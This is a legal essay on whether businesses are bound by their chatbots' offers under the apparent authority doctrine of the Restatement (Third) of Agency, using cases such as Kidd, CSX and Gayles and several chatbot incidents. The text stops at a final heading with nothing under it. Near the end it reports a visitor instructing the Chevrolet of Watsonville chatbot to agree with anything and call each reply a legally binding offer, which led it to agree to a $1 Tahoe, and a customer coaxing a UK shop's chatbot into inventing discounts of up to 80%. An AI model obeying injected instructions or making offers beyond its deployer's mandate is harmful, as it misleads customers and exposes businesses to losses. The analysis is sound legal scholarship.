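# Apparent authority in the Restatement (Third) of Agency and its application to business chatbots

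## The rule, and whether software can be an agent under it

Apparent authority is a rule of agency law, which covers people who act on behalf of others. It binds a business to a deal that its representative had no permission to make, if the business itself led the other party to reasonably believe that the representative had permission. In the United States, the usual starting point is the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006). The Institute is a private organization of judges, practising lawyers and law professors. Its Restatements condense American court decisions into numbered sections, each with comments and illustrations. A Restatement is not a statute, so courts do not have to follow it, though they often do.

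Every apparent authority problem involves three parties. The principal is the person or business that someone else acts for. The agent is the person who agrees to act for the principal and under its control. The third party is the outsider who deals with the agent, usually a customer.

### The clerk who gives 20% off

The owner of a furniture store tells a sales clerk to give customers at most 10% off. A customer haggles over a $1,000 sofa, and the clerk agrees to 20%. Does the store have to sell at $800?

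The customer cannot rely on actual authority. Under § 2.01, an agent has actual authority for an act if the agent reasonably believes, based on what the principal has conveyed to the agent, that the principal wishes it. This leaves the agent some latitude. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, imagine an assistant whose boss hands over an urgent document, due 250 miles away by nine the next morning, and gives no instructions about cost. An assistant who picks a $150 courier over a $75 one probably has actual authority, because the urgency makes that a fair reading of the request. The clerk does not have this latitude, because the owner specified a number.

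Apparent authority can still hold the store to the $800. Section 2.03 defines it as a power to affect the principal's legal relations with third parties, and § 3.03 sets out how it arises. Both sections contain the same two elements:

1. The principal makes a manifestation (words or conduct that convey assent or intention to others) that someone has authority to act for it.
2. The third party reasonably believes that this person has the authority, and the belief is traceable to the principal's manifestation.

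The manifestation here is the owner's conduct in putting the clerk on the sales floor to quote prices. The customer doesn't know about the cap, and 20% off a sofa is the sort of discount sales clerks give, so the customer's belief is reasonable and the store must sell the sofa for $800. At 90% off, the customer should have doubted the clerk's authority. If a stranger had wandered in and claimed to work there, the store would not be bound, because the customer's belief would have come from the stranger's words and not from anything the store did. According to Open Casebook's teaching note *Apparent Authority* (2024), both actual and apparent authority require a reasonable belief that traces back to the principal. The agent must hold that belief for actual authority, and the third party must hold it for apparent authority.

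Courts have decided real cases like that of the hypothetical clerk. Deborah DeMott, the Duke law professor who served as the Restatement's Reporter (its principal drafter), describes one in *Agency Law in Cyberspace* (2006). Thomas Edison's record company hired singers for recitals that compared their live voices with its recordings. It had told its hiring agent to promise the singers payment only from each recital's revenue. The agent instead promised them unconditional pay, as was standard in the music business, and in *Kidd v. Thomas A. Edison, Inc.* (1917) the court held the company to that promise. The singers had no reason to suspect a private restriction that was unheard of in their trade.

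Desai and Riedl point out that without a rule like this, a principal could keep the profitable contracts its agents made and disown the rest. DeMott adds another reason for the rule, which is that some principals give permission, regret the result, and then deny having given it. The customer can rarely prove what the owner and the clerk said in private. A customer who deals with a chatbot has the same trouble, because its instructions are normally just as private.

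### Why a program cannot be the agent

Suppose the store replaces the clerk with a chatbot on its website. The store writes the 10% cap into the chatbot's instructions, but the chatbot offers a customer 20% anyway. Before considering either element of apparent authority, we have to address the objection that software cannot be an agent.

Section 1.01 defines agency as a fiduciary relationship, in which the agent must put the principal's interests first. It arises when "one person" manifests assent that "another person" shall act on its behalf and subject to its control, and the other consents. Both parties must therefore be persons. Under § 1.04, as Powell explains in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*, a person is an individual, a governmental body, or an organization or other entity with the legal capacity to hold rights and incur obligations. This includes corporations but not chatbots.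 Comment e to § 1.04 states that a computer program "is not capable of acting as a principal or ...", and neither are inanimate objects or nonhuman animals.

Software can be an instrumentality, a thing through which a person acts, and the law attributes its effects to that person.

The comment illustrates this with a dog named Fidelis, an example that *Can Chatbot Interactions Lead To Enforceable Contracts?* (Helms, Krieser and Wolf, 2024) uses to explain the position of chatbots. Fidelis's owner has trained the dog to fetch beer. The shopkeeper loads the beer into the dog's pack and bills the owner under an arrangement the two of them made earlier. Fidelis then starts making trips that the owner didn't order, and the owner refuses to pay for those. The owner has to pay, even though Fidelis is not an agent and has no authority, because the shopkeeper "had no notice" that the owner had not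 directed some of the trips.

That reason rests on two facts that are very close to the two elements of apparent authority, even though the Restatement rules out any agent in this case. The owner set up the arrangement, and the shopkeeper had no grounds to tell an ordered trip from an unordered one.

DeMott applied the same reasoning to software in the year the Restatement came out. Her subject was the "electronic agent", a statutory term for a program that acts or responds without an individual reviewing what it does. For agency law, she wrote, such a program is the instrumentality of whoever uses it, on a par with a typewriter, a calculator or a fax machine. It follows that the user cannot plead what an employer sometimes can, that the employee had gone off on a "frolic" of his own, outside the scope of the job. (What comment e and DeMott have to offer on malfunctions that nobody anticipated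 raises separate questions about the customer's belief.)

Under the Restatement, even the most capable software cannot be an agent, because the bar does not depend on competence. DeMott notes that a minor with a minimum of physical and mental ability can act as an agent, and can bind an adult to a contract that would not bind the minor. A ship, however, cannot appoint a lawyer, even though maritime usage refers to "ships' agents".

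Powell wants the law to recognize autonomous systems as persons and sees room for this in the Restatement's text. Comment e describes programs as instrumentalities "at present", and Joseph Sommer, in the article cited in its reporter's notes, has in mind a machine that merely follows its programming. Powell argues that this description no longer fits systems that can handle events their makers did not anticipate, which is probably right. But besides lacking volition, Sommer's programmed machine owes no duties, cannot sue or be sued, and has no interests of its own. Better engineering does not give a machine legal duties or the capacity to sue and be sued, because the law confers those. Powell's fallback is a limited liability company with no human members and a program in control of it, but if that worked, the agent would be the company.

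### What the electronic transactions statute adds

Legislation supports the same conclusion. The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) is a model statute that, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, the District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted. The Act defines "electronic agent" and "person" separately. DeMott notes that its definition of a person excludes electronic agents, and that its official commentary describes them as machines, tools of the people who use them. She reads the federal statute on electronic signatures the same way.

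In *Algorithmic Contracts*, Scholz (2018) reads the Act as treating algorithms as agents. The definitions and commentary are against that reading, although the label suggests it.

Under Minnesota's version of the Act, *Minnesota Statutes* § 325L.14 (2025), a contract may arise between an individual and an electronic agent, and two electronic agents may form one even if no individual was aware of what they did. It is therefore no defense for the furniture store that no employee saw the 20% offer before it went out. But the same section leaves the terms of the contract to "the substantive law applicable to it", so whether the offer commits the store to $800 is a question of common law.

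### "An agent or other actor"

The inclusion of software can be argued from the text of section 2.03, which describes apparent authority as a power "held by an agent or other actor". The words "or other actor" suggest that the rule extends beyond agents. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) describes AI agents as "not mere tools, but actors", since they can carry out complex goals on their own. If that is right, an AI agent could be an "other actor" under section 2.03.

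Section 3.05 is the main obstacle to treating software as an actor. It provides that "any person" may ordinarily receive the power to affect another's legal relations, and its next sentence calls that person "the actor". Apparent authority is such a power. The natural reading is that "actor" in the Restatement means a person who may or may not be an agent, and § 2.03 needs a word for such people. Suppose a store owner lets a friend mind the sales floor for an afternoon without asking the friend to sell anything, or fires a clerk on Monday but leaves him at the counter on Tuesday. Neither is an agent when selling to a customer, who could reasonably take either for one. Section 3.11 expressly covers the fired clerk, providing that the end of actual authority does not by itself end apparent authority.

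The heading of § 3.05 mentions only capacity to act as an *agent*, but this is weak support for arguing that "other actors" are unregulated. That argument implies that the drafters excluded programs in a comment written about them, then included them through two general words elsewhere. Kolt's phrase does not support the argument either, because it describes what the technology does and is not about § 2.03.

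### The case for treating programs as legal agents

The best-known argument on the other side predates the Restatement and does not depend on its wording. In *Artificial Agents* (2004), Samir Chopra and Laurence White started from what they called the contracting problem. When a shopping website makes a sale, the only possible parties are the buyer and the business, because the program is not a legal person. Yet the business is unaware of each particular sale, so it is unclear how it can have agreed to the terms.

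The common answer treats the program as a tool and attributes everything it does to its operator. Chopra and White objected that this makes the operator answer for all of the program's behaviour, however erratic. It therefore puts a heavier burden on someone who uses software than on someone who employs a person, since the employer is not bound by deals outside the agent's actual or apparent authority. The two writers considered two fixes from contract law: treating the website as an offer to all the world, like a vending machine, or relying only on the intention the operator outwardly showed. Because agency law already has rules for attributing one party's acts to another, they also considered applying it literally, with the program as the operator's legal agent but without legal personality.

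They rejected the objection that a program cannot consent because it is not a person, noting that Roman slaves were not legal persons either and still made contracts for their masters. They also rejected the objection that a program lacks the intellect to exchange promises, arguing that outward performance should be enough because a website that sends the right confirmation and updates the right database does what a telephone clerk does, and more reliably. Some legal systems require a contract between principal and agent, which a program could not make, but Anglo-American law requires only that the principal be willing for the agent to bind it. An agent must also be of sound mind and understand the nature of the act, and they accepted that this doctrine would need adapting for programs without human-like intelligence.

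In 2004 they expected the tool theory to survive for some time "on grounds of convenience and justice". They later went further. *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (Blackman, 2012) reproduces an abstract arguing that the most satisfying solution is to grant such programs "a limited form of legal agency".

The Roman example shows that a legal system can attribute contracts through a being it does not count as a person, but not that American agency law does so. Two years later, § 1.01 and comment e of the Restatement took the opposite position. The comparison with software is also loose, because a slave was a human being who understood orders and could fear punishment, and agency law depends on such capacities to keep agents in line. Desai and Riedl write that software is not aware of penalties in the way a person worried about liability is, and they think it is a mistake to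 equate the two kinds of agent at all.

The complaint that the tool theory is too harsh has more force, but comment e's illustration of the dog largely answers it. Chopra and White noted that the theory would make the operator liable for erratic behaviour "unless a reasonableness requirement were imported into it". The illustration contains something very like that requirement, because the owner's liability depends on the shopkeeper having had no notice. Since the Restatement's version of the theory already has this limit, there is much less to gain from calling the program an agent.

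Treating a chatbot as an agent might even leave a customer worse off. Scholz wants courts to treat contracting algorithms as "constructive agents", which are agents for purposes of accountability but lack personhood. Scholz expects most of their authority to come from ratification, meaning that the company accepts the deal afterwards. On this view, a company should be bound only if there is objective evidence that it knew of the algorithm's act and intended to be bound. A human approval step for each transaction would provide that evidence. Scholz was thinking mainly of opaque algorithms in settings such as high-speed trading, where both sides may be sophisticated. Under this test, the store could look at the chatbot's 20% offer on the sofa, decline to approve it, and owe nothing, which would leave the customer worse off than the shopkeeper who served Fidelis.

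### What is missing without a human agent

A chatbot cannot consent to act as an agent, and it cannot have actual authority either. Under § 2.01, actual authority depends on the agent's reasonable belief about what the principal wishes, and it makes no sense to ask what a chatbot reasonably believed about its instructions, as one can ask of the assistant with the courier. Strictly speaking, a chatbot that offers the 10% discount the store intended has no more actual authority than one that offers 20%. If the store is liable for these offers, it is because of its own conduct in putting the chatbot to use.

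A program also has no duties to the principal. A clerk owes the store loyalty under § 8.01, and under § 8.09 he must stay within his actual authority and obey lawful instructions. If he discounts a sofa by $100 more than he is allowed to, the store can dismiss him and in principle recover the money. The store cannot dismiss a program or recover money from it, though it can correct or withdraw the software and may have a contract claim against the developer. The lack of these remedies need not affect the customer, whose rights under § 2.03 do not depend on whether the clerk fulfilled his duties to the store.

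When a chatbot takes the place of a human agent, the customer loses a possible second defendant. Under section 6.10, a person who purports to contract on someone else's behalf without the power to bind them impliedly warrants to the third party that the authority exists. The supposed agent owes damages for breach of that warranty, including the benefit the third party expected from the deal. There is no liability if the principal ratifies the contract, if the supposed agent gave notice that there was no warranty, or if the third party knew that actual authority was lacking.

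If a clerk offers 20% off a $1,000 sofa, apparent authority gives him the power to bind the store, so he does not breach the implied warranty of authority under § 6.10. If he instead offers the sofa for $400, a court may find that the customer honestly but unreasonably believed he had authority. The store would then owe nothing, but the wording of § 6.10 would still let the customer claim the lost $600 from the clerk, since only actual knowledge that he lacked authority defeats the claim. If a chatbot made the offer, the customer would have no one to sue in the clerk's place.

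This gap seems small. Chopra and White thought the warranty "not a particularly important or much-relied upon doctrine", and a sales clerk is seldom worth suing. The gap affects customers whose belief in the chatbot's authority was unreasonable. Some may have other claims against the deployer, through estoppel under § 2.05 or negligent misrepresentation. A Canadian tribunal decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* on the ground of negligent misrepresentation in 2024, though it was not applying the Restatement.

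### The rule by analogy

A court that follows comment e therefore cannot hold that a chatbot had apparent authority in the strict sense, but it can ask the same questions about the chatbot as an instrumentality. Helms and colleagues ask whether customers reasonably understand the chatbot to be an authorized instrumentality of the company, a test they call analogous to apparent authority. The manifestation is whatever the company did to present the chatbot as a way of dealing with the company. The required belief changes slightly, in that the customer must reasonably believe that the company stands behind what the chatbot offers, whatever the customer thinks about the software's legal status.

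The dog example shows that this belief has limits even when no agent is involved. Under the Restatement, a person has notice of a fact if they know it or have reason to know it. If the owner had phoned the shop to cancel the arrangement, or if Fidelis had turned up six times in one afternoon, the shopkeeper could hardly have claimed to lack notice, and the owner would have had a good defense against paying the bill. The store's customer is in the same position as the shopkeeper. The 20% offer binds the store unless something about the offer, or about how the store presented its chatbot, gave the customer reason to know that the store had not approved it.

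## How a business holds out a chatbot as authorized

Under § 1.03 of the Restatement, a person manifests assent or intention through written or spoken words or other conduct. For a store with a chatbot, this can include the heading it gives the chat window, the page it puts the window on, and the buttons it places underneath. The store doesn't have to announce that the chatbot may give discounts. But the customer must be able to observe the conduct, so a 10% discount cap in the chatbot's private instructions doesn't narrow what the store has shown her.

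Apparent authority requires some conduct by the principal toward the third party. In *Gayles v. Sky Zone Trampoline Park* (2021), one parent at a birthday party signed the park's electronic waiver for ten children, certifying that she was their parent or guardian, or held a power of attorney. None of the other parents had given her one. A boy broke his leg, and the park tried to hold his mother to the waiver's arbitration clause, but a New Jersey appeals court ruled against the park. Under comment b to § 3.03, apparent authority originates in "expressive conduct by the principal toward a third party", and the boy's mother had not communicated with the park, even indirectly. Some acts are clear enough under the comment to make words unnecessary, but leaving a child with a friend's family was not one of them.

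A business that puts a chatbot on its own website has plainly done something its customers can see. It is harder to say how much they may infer from it, and two cases about human agents show the range of possible answers.

### An e-mail address and a job

In August 2003, Albert Arillotta sent CSX Transportation an unsolicited e-mail about buying old railcars for scrap. He wrote that he was from "interstate demolition and recovery express", and his address ended in recoveryexpress.com. He was a partner only in Interstate Demolition. Two Recovery Express officers had a personal stake in that firm, so Recovery let it share its office, phones and e-mail. After some phone calls, CSX let Arillotta have the cars. His check bounced, Interstate Demolition folded, and CSX sued Recovery for the unpaid $115,757.36.

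In *CSX Transportation, Inc. v. Recovery Express, Inc.* (2006), Judge Young of the federal district court in Massachusetts sorted the evidence by who had supplied it. The shared street address and phone number were "red herrings", because CSX had them from Arillotta. The only act of Recovery's that CSX knew about was giving him an e-mail address. If that were enough, the judge reasoned, a night watchman with a company address could sign the same contracts as the president. Recovery owed nothing. (The court worked from a 2001 draft of the Restatement, but the definition in § 2.03 reads the same in the final text.)

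The judge compared the address to business cards, company cars and stationery, and found no case in which one of these had been enough by itself to create apparent authority. He did find a case that pointed toward apparent authority, in which the card named its holder as vice president and the holder had also negotiated the contract. DeMott explains that a logo shows that two parties have some connection, while a title indicates the kind of thing its holder may do. A title helps a customer only if the customer knows about it, so a store does not hold out its chatbot as authorized by calling it "senior sales adviser" in internal documents.

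In *Kidd v. Thomas A. Edison, Inc.* (1917), a record company had to honor its agent's promise of unconditional pay to a singer. The agent, Fuller, engaged singers for recitals, and Judge Learned Hand measured his authority by the customary powers of people who do that job, giving little weight to titles. The recitals were a new kind of advertising, but this gave a singer no reason to suspect an unusual payment term, since she would naturally suppose that the company was paying for its own publicity. She also did not have to check with Maxwell, who had given Fuller his instructions, because the company had chosen Fuller precisely so that nobody would need to. The jury awarded the singer the full $6,885.45 she asked for. On appeal, the Second Circuit in *Thomas A. Edison, Inc. v. Kidd* (1917) thought it highly improbable that a popular singer would commit herself for nearly six months on the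 chance of being paid nothing.

The result in *Kidd* fits the Restatement better than its reasoning does. Hand thought it "only a fiction" to say that a company had misled someone it never communicated with. He based the rule on policy instead, reasoning that whoever selects another to act with some discretion has "vouched to some extent for his reliability". The Restatement requires a manifestation, so § 2.03 covers the case only if giving Fuller the post counts as one. DeMott reads it that way. A District of Columbia court took the same view under the previous Restatement in *Makins v. District of Columbia*, accepting that putting an agent in a position can be enough without an overt statement. This is less of a problem for a chatbot than it was for Fuller, because the store that deploys the chatbot addresses the public directly.

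### Order tracking, general questions and claims

Suppose the furniture store heads its chat window "Track your order". The chatbot gives a customer whose sofa is late a new delivery date, then promises her $300 off. She can fairly hold the store to the date, or at least treat it as the store's own information. She has little evidence that the chatbot was authorized to offer the $300 beyond the fact that it belongs to the store, and CSX had about as much evidence of Arillotta's authority. A $20 credit for the delay would be a closer call, since people who handle late orders often give such credits.

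The heading "Ask us anything" is a harder case. It covers any subject, but it invites only questions, and a person at an information desk can explain the returns policy without having any power to waive it. So the customer has good reason to take the chatbot's account of the policy as the store's, but much less reason to think it can make an exception for her. Custom could change this, because under comment d to § 2.03, which the court in *Gayles* quotes, industry practices bear on whether a belief in someone's authority is reasonable. If general-purpose assistants in online shops routinely issued refunds, customers would come to expect it of them, as singers expected to be paid.

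Past dealings also matter, but the business can undo their effect. *CNE Direct, Inc. v. BlackBerry Corporation* (2016) concerned a reseller of surplus phone parts who called himself BlackBerry's "agent". In 2011 BlackBerry had asked a buyer to name BlackBerry as the supplier on a purchase order, and the First Circuit accepted that the buyer might then have reasonably taken the reseller for BlackBerry's selling agent. But in 2012 BlackBerry told the buyer to take its complaints to the reseller, and from 2013 the order forms named the reseller as supplier. The belief was no longer reasonable when a deal collapsed that November. One judge would have left the apparent authority question to a jury. The court also applied Massachusetts law and the older Restatement. Still, a store whose chatbot has honored three refunds could similarly tell customers that refunds now go through staff.

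A customer's case is strongest when the business puts the chatbot in a role where a person would normally quote prices or settle claims. KSL's *What is a company's obligation when AI chatbot makes a promise* describes such a dispute in Utah, which never reached court. Robert Brown used Choice Home Warranty's online chat to ask the company to replace a failing air conditioner. He turned down a first offer that would have cost him $1,800 and asked for the maximum payout of $3,000. He received messages approving "the payout option of $3,000.00" and assuring him that the payment was under way. When it didn't come, he phoned and learned that he had been dealing with an AI system about a week old, which the representative said was "miscommunicating to people". The company refused to pay, but did so after KSL contacted it.

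Brown would have had a good argument for apparent authority under § 3.03. The company sent policyholders to this chat with their claims, and the chat made offers and took counteroffers, as a claims adjuster does. By his account, the contract provided for cash in place of a repair. If the company had set a lower limit for the chatbot, Brown did not know about it, just as the singers did not know about Fuller's limit. His argument also holds even though he mistook the software for a person, because what he believed about the company's claims desk was true.

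Katie Hass, who directs Utah's Division of Consumer Protection, told KSL that "the chatbot did it" would be no excuse, but she was talking about deceptive practices, and the state did not investigate. The company's payment isn't a concession about agency law either, since $3,000 is a small amount to pay to end bad publicity.

### When the chatbot vouches for itself

A human agent cannot acquire authority by claiming to have it. Under the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *Apparent Agency*, an apparent agency relationship "can never arise solely from the acts of the alleged agent". In a hypothetical from Open Casebook's *Agency Law* (2025), a bicycle repairer puts on the "store manager" badge while the owner is at lunch and starts selling bikes at a discount. Customers can see the title on the badge, but the owner never gave him that title.

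An order-tracking chatbot might tell a customer, "I can approve this refund." If a human agent said this, the statement alone would not create apparent authority, because the customer's belief must be traceable to something the principal said or did. But the chatbot is an instrumentality of the store. If its words therefore count as the store's, the store itself has told the customer that its chatbot can approve refunds, and her belief is traceable to the principal.

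There is a decent case for accepting that result, because the sentence appears on the store's page under the store's name. The store would have to answer for it if an employee had typed it into the help pages, and the customer cannot tell a greeting that an employee wrote from a reply that the model generated. But tracing would then no longer limit apparent authority. A chatbot's statements could override whatever label the store gave it, and a customer could prompt it to make those statements. Courts would also have little need for apparent authority, because if "we will refund you $300" is the store's own sentence, it is also the store's own offer. They would only have to decide whether the customer had reason to know that the store did not mean it.

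The alternative is to treat the chatbot's statements about its own powers as the court treated Arillotta's, and to count only what the store did in deploying it. This preserves the rule in § 3.03, but a customer who believed the chatbot's "I can approve this" could not establish apparent authority under that section. It also favors a store that gives its chatbot a modest label but doesn't restrict what it says. And it is odd to hold that a program cannot be an agent, yet treat it as a separate speaker whose claims the store may disown.

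The choice hardly matters for the Utah chat, because the company had already put the software in charge of Brown's claim and he did not need to rely on the software's own statements about its authority. It matters for chatbots with narrower roles, where Hand's opinion suggests a workable line. He expected the outsider to have first "assured himself widely of the character of the agent's mandate". After that, the principal is responsible for the agent's minor deviations. On this approach, the chatbot's label and placement would set its mandate, and its generated text could fill in the details but not enlarge the mandate. The tracking chatbot could commit the store to delivery on Tuesday rather than Thursday, but could not give itself authority over refunds. The Restatement's example of a dog that fetches beer supports the same approach, since the shopkeeper relied on an arrangement he had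 made with the owner.

This line weakens if the store learns from its chat logs that the tracking chatbot keeps claiming to approve refunds, and leaves it running for another six months. Leaving it running is the store's own conduct.

### The vendor behind the chatbot

Most stores will not have built their own chatbots. Lee (2025), in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, argues that agency law cannot adequately deal with developers, who keep a "persistent, extensive, obscured, though incomplete influence" over what an AI agent does for its user. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, had already used the term "shadow principals" for developers, platform providers and advertisers.

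Section 3.03 binds the person who makes the manifestation, and a vendor's hidden influence on a chatbot can't be a manifestation because customers don't see it. They see the store's name. If the vendor's default settings make the chatbot introduce itself as a "personal deals expert", the store adopted that description by publishing it. A "powered by" line associates the vendor with the chatbot about as loosely as the e-mail address associated Recovery with Arillotta, and nobody reading it would think that the vendor was the seller.

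So the customer's claim is against the store, however much the vendor's training shaped the sentence she relied on. Lee's complaint still applies in another form, because the company with the most influence over the words may have no apparent authority liability for them. The store has to look to its contract with the vendor for recourse.

The influence matters more when the AI agent shops for a user. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, imagine a user who wants an item for under $500. The AI agent finds it at $425 but buys it at $450 because the company behind the AI agent has a deal with the more expensive seller. The purchase is within the user's limit, so it probably stands, and the user's complaint is against the company that steered the purchase. If the price had gone over the limit, a seller that had paid for the steering would have trouble claiming it innocently believed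 the AI agent had authority.

### Away from the deployer's website

A business presents the chatbot on its own site with headings, prices and a brand, but suppliers see little of this when an AI agent e-mails them or logs in to their systems. If the furniture store's AI agent orders timber from an address at the store's domain, the supplier is in much the same position as CSX. An address that begins with "purchasing" is better evidence, provided the store assigned it, because it works like a title. A signature reading "Head of Procurement" that the software composed for itself is like the bicycle repairer's badge. A supplier whose website makes the AI agent tick "I am authorized to accept these terms" gains no more from this than the trampoline park did.

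Login credentials, like an e-mail address, don't show the limits of the user's authority, but with a login this hurts the store rather than the supplier. CSX knew it was dealing with a man who might or might not speak for Recovery. A supplier that receives an order through the store's own account may not realize it is dealing with anything but the store. What the account can ordinarily do sets the supplier's expectations, much as Fuller's job set the singers', and an instruction to spend at most $2,000 is as private as Fuller's was.

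South, Marro and colleagues (2025) raise practical concerns about this silence in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*. In one of their examples, a physician's AI agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with basic credentials, and the portal gives it the same access as a physician. That access covers every record, including a video that the text-only agent cannot process. The agent diagnoses from the text alone and adds a routine caveat, which the physician overlooks.

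South and colleagues point out that a limit written into a prompt never reaches the service at the other end. They propose that the user instead issue the AI agent a signed digital credential that identifies the software and the user and lists what the user has permitted. The service could verify all of this before acting. The design extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, existing protocols for logging in and granting access, such as letting an application read someone's calendar.

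Such a credential would be close to an ideal manifestation in the Restatement's terms, because it comes from the principal, reaches the third party, and states the scope of the agent's authority. If CSX had had one to check, it would not have had to guess from a domain name. But the credential would also bind the supplier to the limits it discloses. A timber merchant that receives a credential capped at $2,000 and accepts an order for $5,000 cannot invoke *Kidd*, because the limit is no longer secret.

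## What the customer may reasonably believe, and outputs nobody foresaw

Customers using a chatbot rarely see a cap like the one in the timber merchant's credential, so their claims depend mostly on the second element of apparent authority, reasonable belief.

The customer must actually believe that the business authorized the offer, which excludes anyone who notices the error and accepts anyway. A sensible person in her position must also be able to hold that belief. Merely asserting the belief, as the trampoline park did in *Gayles*, isn't enough, according to the New Jersey Courts' summary of the case.

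Under § 3.11(2) of the Restatement, apparent authority ends once the third party can no longer reasonably believe that the agent still has actual authority. For example, a fired clerk loses apparent authority with a customer who has heard of the dismissal. A chatbot has no actual authority to lose, but the same limit applies by analogy. In a long chat, the customer's belief can stop being reasonable between one message and the next, so the store is responsible for what she accepted before she had reason for doubt, but not for what she extracted afterwards.

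### "Quinn from BMW Toronto"

In 2026 Zack Giacomelli wanted to sell his 2021 BMW X3 back to BMW Toronto, which had sold it to him used in 2023. The car was in the dealer's workshop, and he was facing a major repair bill. When he contacted the dealer, he got a text from "Quinn", which asked about the car and offered C$27,162.79, exactly what he still owed on it. A salesperson then phoned to say that Quinn was a chatbot, the offer was an error, and the dealer would pay at most C$20,000. CBC News first reported the story, and Edelstein (2026) retells it in *BMW Dealer Forced to Pay $5,000 Extra for Used X3*.

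No court ruled on this dispute, and a Canadian court would not have applied the Restatement, but the facts are still a good test of it.

Giacomelli had written to the dealer, and the reply came from "Quinn from BMW Toronto", according to Jalopnik's *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It*. He therefore did not have to rely on the software's own output to know whom it represented. The dealer's sales manager, Scott Shadbolt, told CBC that Quinn was never programmed to negotiate on its own, only to relay buy-back offers that employees had worked out. He meant this as an explanation, but it comes close to conceding the first element, a manifestation by the dealer. If a dealer sends its real offers through a channel, customers will take the offers that arrive through it as real. The requirement that an employee set the figure first was private, like the Edison company's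 limit on its agent in *Kidd*.

Giacomelli's belief that the dealer was offering him the money is easy to establish, and nothing suggests that he doubted it. "I felt this Quinn person was finally hearing me out," he said, as quoted in Carscoops' *A BMW Dealership Let An AI Make Offers, It Cost Them $7,000*. The chatbot never identified itself as AI, but his mistaking it for a person matters no more than Brown's mistake did in Utah.

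The offer was about 36% above the dealer's own valuation, but the seller couldn't see that valuation, so the gap doesn't make his belief unreasonable. He knew the car needed work, and so did the dealer, which had it in the workshop. The dealer's best argument is that the offer matched the seller's loan balance to the cent, which an honest valuation seldom does. But Quinn had explained the match by text, saying the deal would leave him with "no money owing, and no cash back", as quoted in The Autopian's *BMW Dealership Honors Terrible Deal Made By Its AI Chatbot*. A dealer that wants a car can sensibly offer to clear the loan on it. A reader commented below that article that the staff who answer a dealership's inquiries have no authority to value trade-ins. That may be so, but a private owner, unlike another car dealer, has no particular reason to know it.

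A court following the Restatement would therefore probably treat the C$27,162.79 as the dealer's own offer. Whether there was a contract is much less clear, because Giacomelli countered with C$28,000, according to The Autopian, or C$28,500, according to Jalopnik. In ordinary contract law, a counter-offer ends the original offer. Quinn replied that the amount seemed reasonable and that "the team" would consider it, then wrote, "Let's lock in today at 3:30."

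A lawyer whom CBC consulted thought the appointment made it reasonable to believe in an agreement. That may be right, but the price is unclear. If Quinn had accepted the counter-offer, the dealer owed the higher sum. If the team still had to consider it, there was no agreement. Apparent authority can make the dealer answerable for Quinn's words, but it can't turn a vague reply into an acceptance. The dealer reinstated the original offer after CBC got in touch, and Giacomelli took it immediately, so nobody had to settle the question.

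### A $1 Tahoe and 80% off

Claims based on two other incidents would be far weaker. In 2023 a visitor to the website of Chevrolet of Watsonville, in California, told the dealership's chatbot to agree with anything the customer said, however ridiculous, and to end each reply by calling it a legally binding offer. The AI Incident Database reproduces the instruction. He then offered $1 for a new Chevrolet Tahoe, and the chatbot agreed. Landymore reports in *Car Dealership Disturbed When Its AI Is Caught Offering Chevys for $1* that the offer went no further and that the software's vendor took the chatbot down.

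The buyer had dictated the chatbot's words, so he can hardly have believed that they expressed the dealer's wishes, and nobody could reasonably believe that a dealer would sell a new SUV for a dollar. Helms and colleagues see almost no chance that a court would enforce such a deal. They mention *Leonard v. Pepsico* (1999), in which a man failed to win a Harrier jet based on a soda commercial. Asked whether a court would enforce the deal if a customer had simply offered the sticker price for the Tahoe, they answer "Maybe". DeMott saw in *CSX* a recurring pattern of "a careless principal and a credulous third party, linked by a devious agent", whereas in Watsonville the third party was devious.

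The British case is closer, though only the shop owner's side of it is public. Hinojosa's *The Bot Gave Away the Store* takes it from a Reddit post of February 2026. The owner used a chatbot to answer questions from 6 p.m. to 9 a.m., and it had worked well for over six months. By the owner's account in dev.ua, a customer then spent an hour with it. He had it demonstrate its arithmetic, asked about percentage discounts on a theoretical order, and pretended to be impressed. The chatbot made up a code for 25% off and later raised the discount to 80%. When the shop's system rejected the code, the customer still paid a deposit on an order worth over £8,000 and typed the code into the comments. He threatened to sue. The owner cancelled the order and refunded the deposit, and no court heard the case.

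It can be reasonable to believe a chatbot that offers a discount. Fortune (2024) describes Nibble, a company that supplies online shops with chatbots that haggle, mostly over clearance stock and expensive items. The British shop's customer might have had a decent argument if the chatbot had offered him 25% off in the first five minutes, when he had only asked about a price, but not after he had coaxed it for an hour and got 80%. Under § 3.11(2) it hardly matters exactly when his belief became unreasonable, because the shop's own system refused the code before he paid anything, and he should have asked a human being then.

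### Malfunctions that look like offers

A store's failure to foresee what its chatbot would do is no defense under §§ 2.03 and 3.03, because foreseeability by the principal is not an element of apparent authority. According to comment e to § 1.04, a program may go wrong "in ways unanticipated by its designer or user", but whoever uses it is in the same legal position as if any other tool had failed.

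Under the comment, the user isn't responsible for every malfunction. If a fax machine prints half the digits of a price as black smudges, the recipient can see that something has gone wrong and can't hold the sender to the remaining digits. Helms and colleagues draw a similar limit for chatbots. If a business has held its chatbot out as a way to make contracts, a malfunction may not excuse the business unless the customer could reasonably have seen that the software wasn't working as intended.

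A language model's mistakes often look just like its correct outputs. Quinn's offer included a figure in dollars and cents, an explanation, and an appointment. The OECD's *BMW Toronto AI Chatbot Offers Incorrect Buy-Back Price, Causing Customer Harm* (2026) classes the episode as a malfunction, while Shadbolt traced it to an employee's miscommunication, which led the chatbot to mistake the loan balance for the purchase price. On either account, Giacomelli could not have told the offer from a correct one. So although comment e treats all tools alike, it is harder on someone who uses a chatbot than on someone who uses a fax machine, because fewer of a chatbot's errors are obvious.

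The difficulty of predicting a chatbot's errors is a poor argument for leaving the loss with the customer, who knew even less about the software than the store that deployed it. The difficulty is real. Desai and Riedl point out that a language model's possible responses are all possible utterances in a natural language, a set that arguably cannot be enumerated, so the store can't test them all. It also can't guess how the software will go wrong, as it can fairly well with a sales clerk. But the store can know that there will be some errors without predicting each one, and it can decide whether the software gets to quote prices at all.

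### Unilateral mistake and the cheapest precaution

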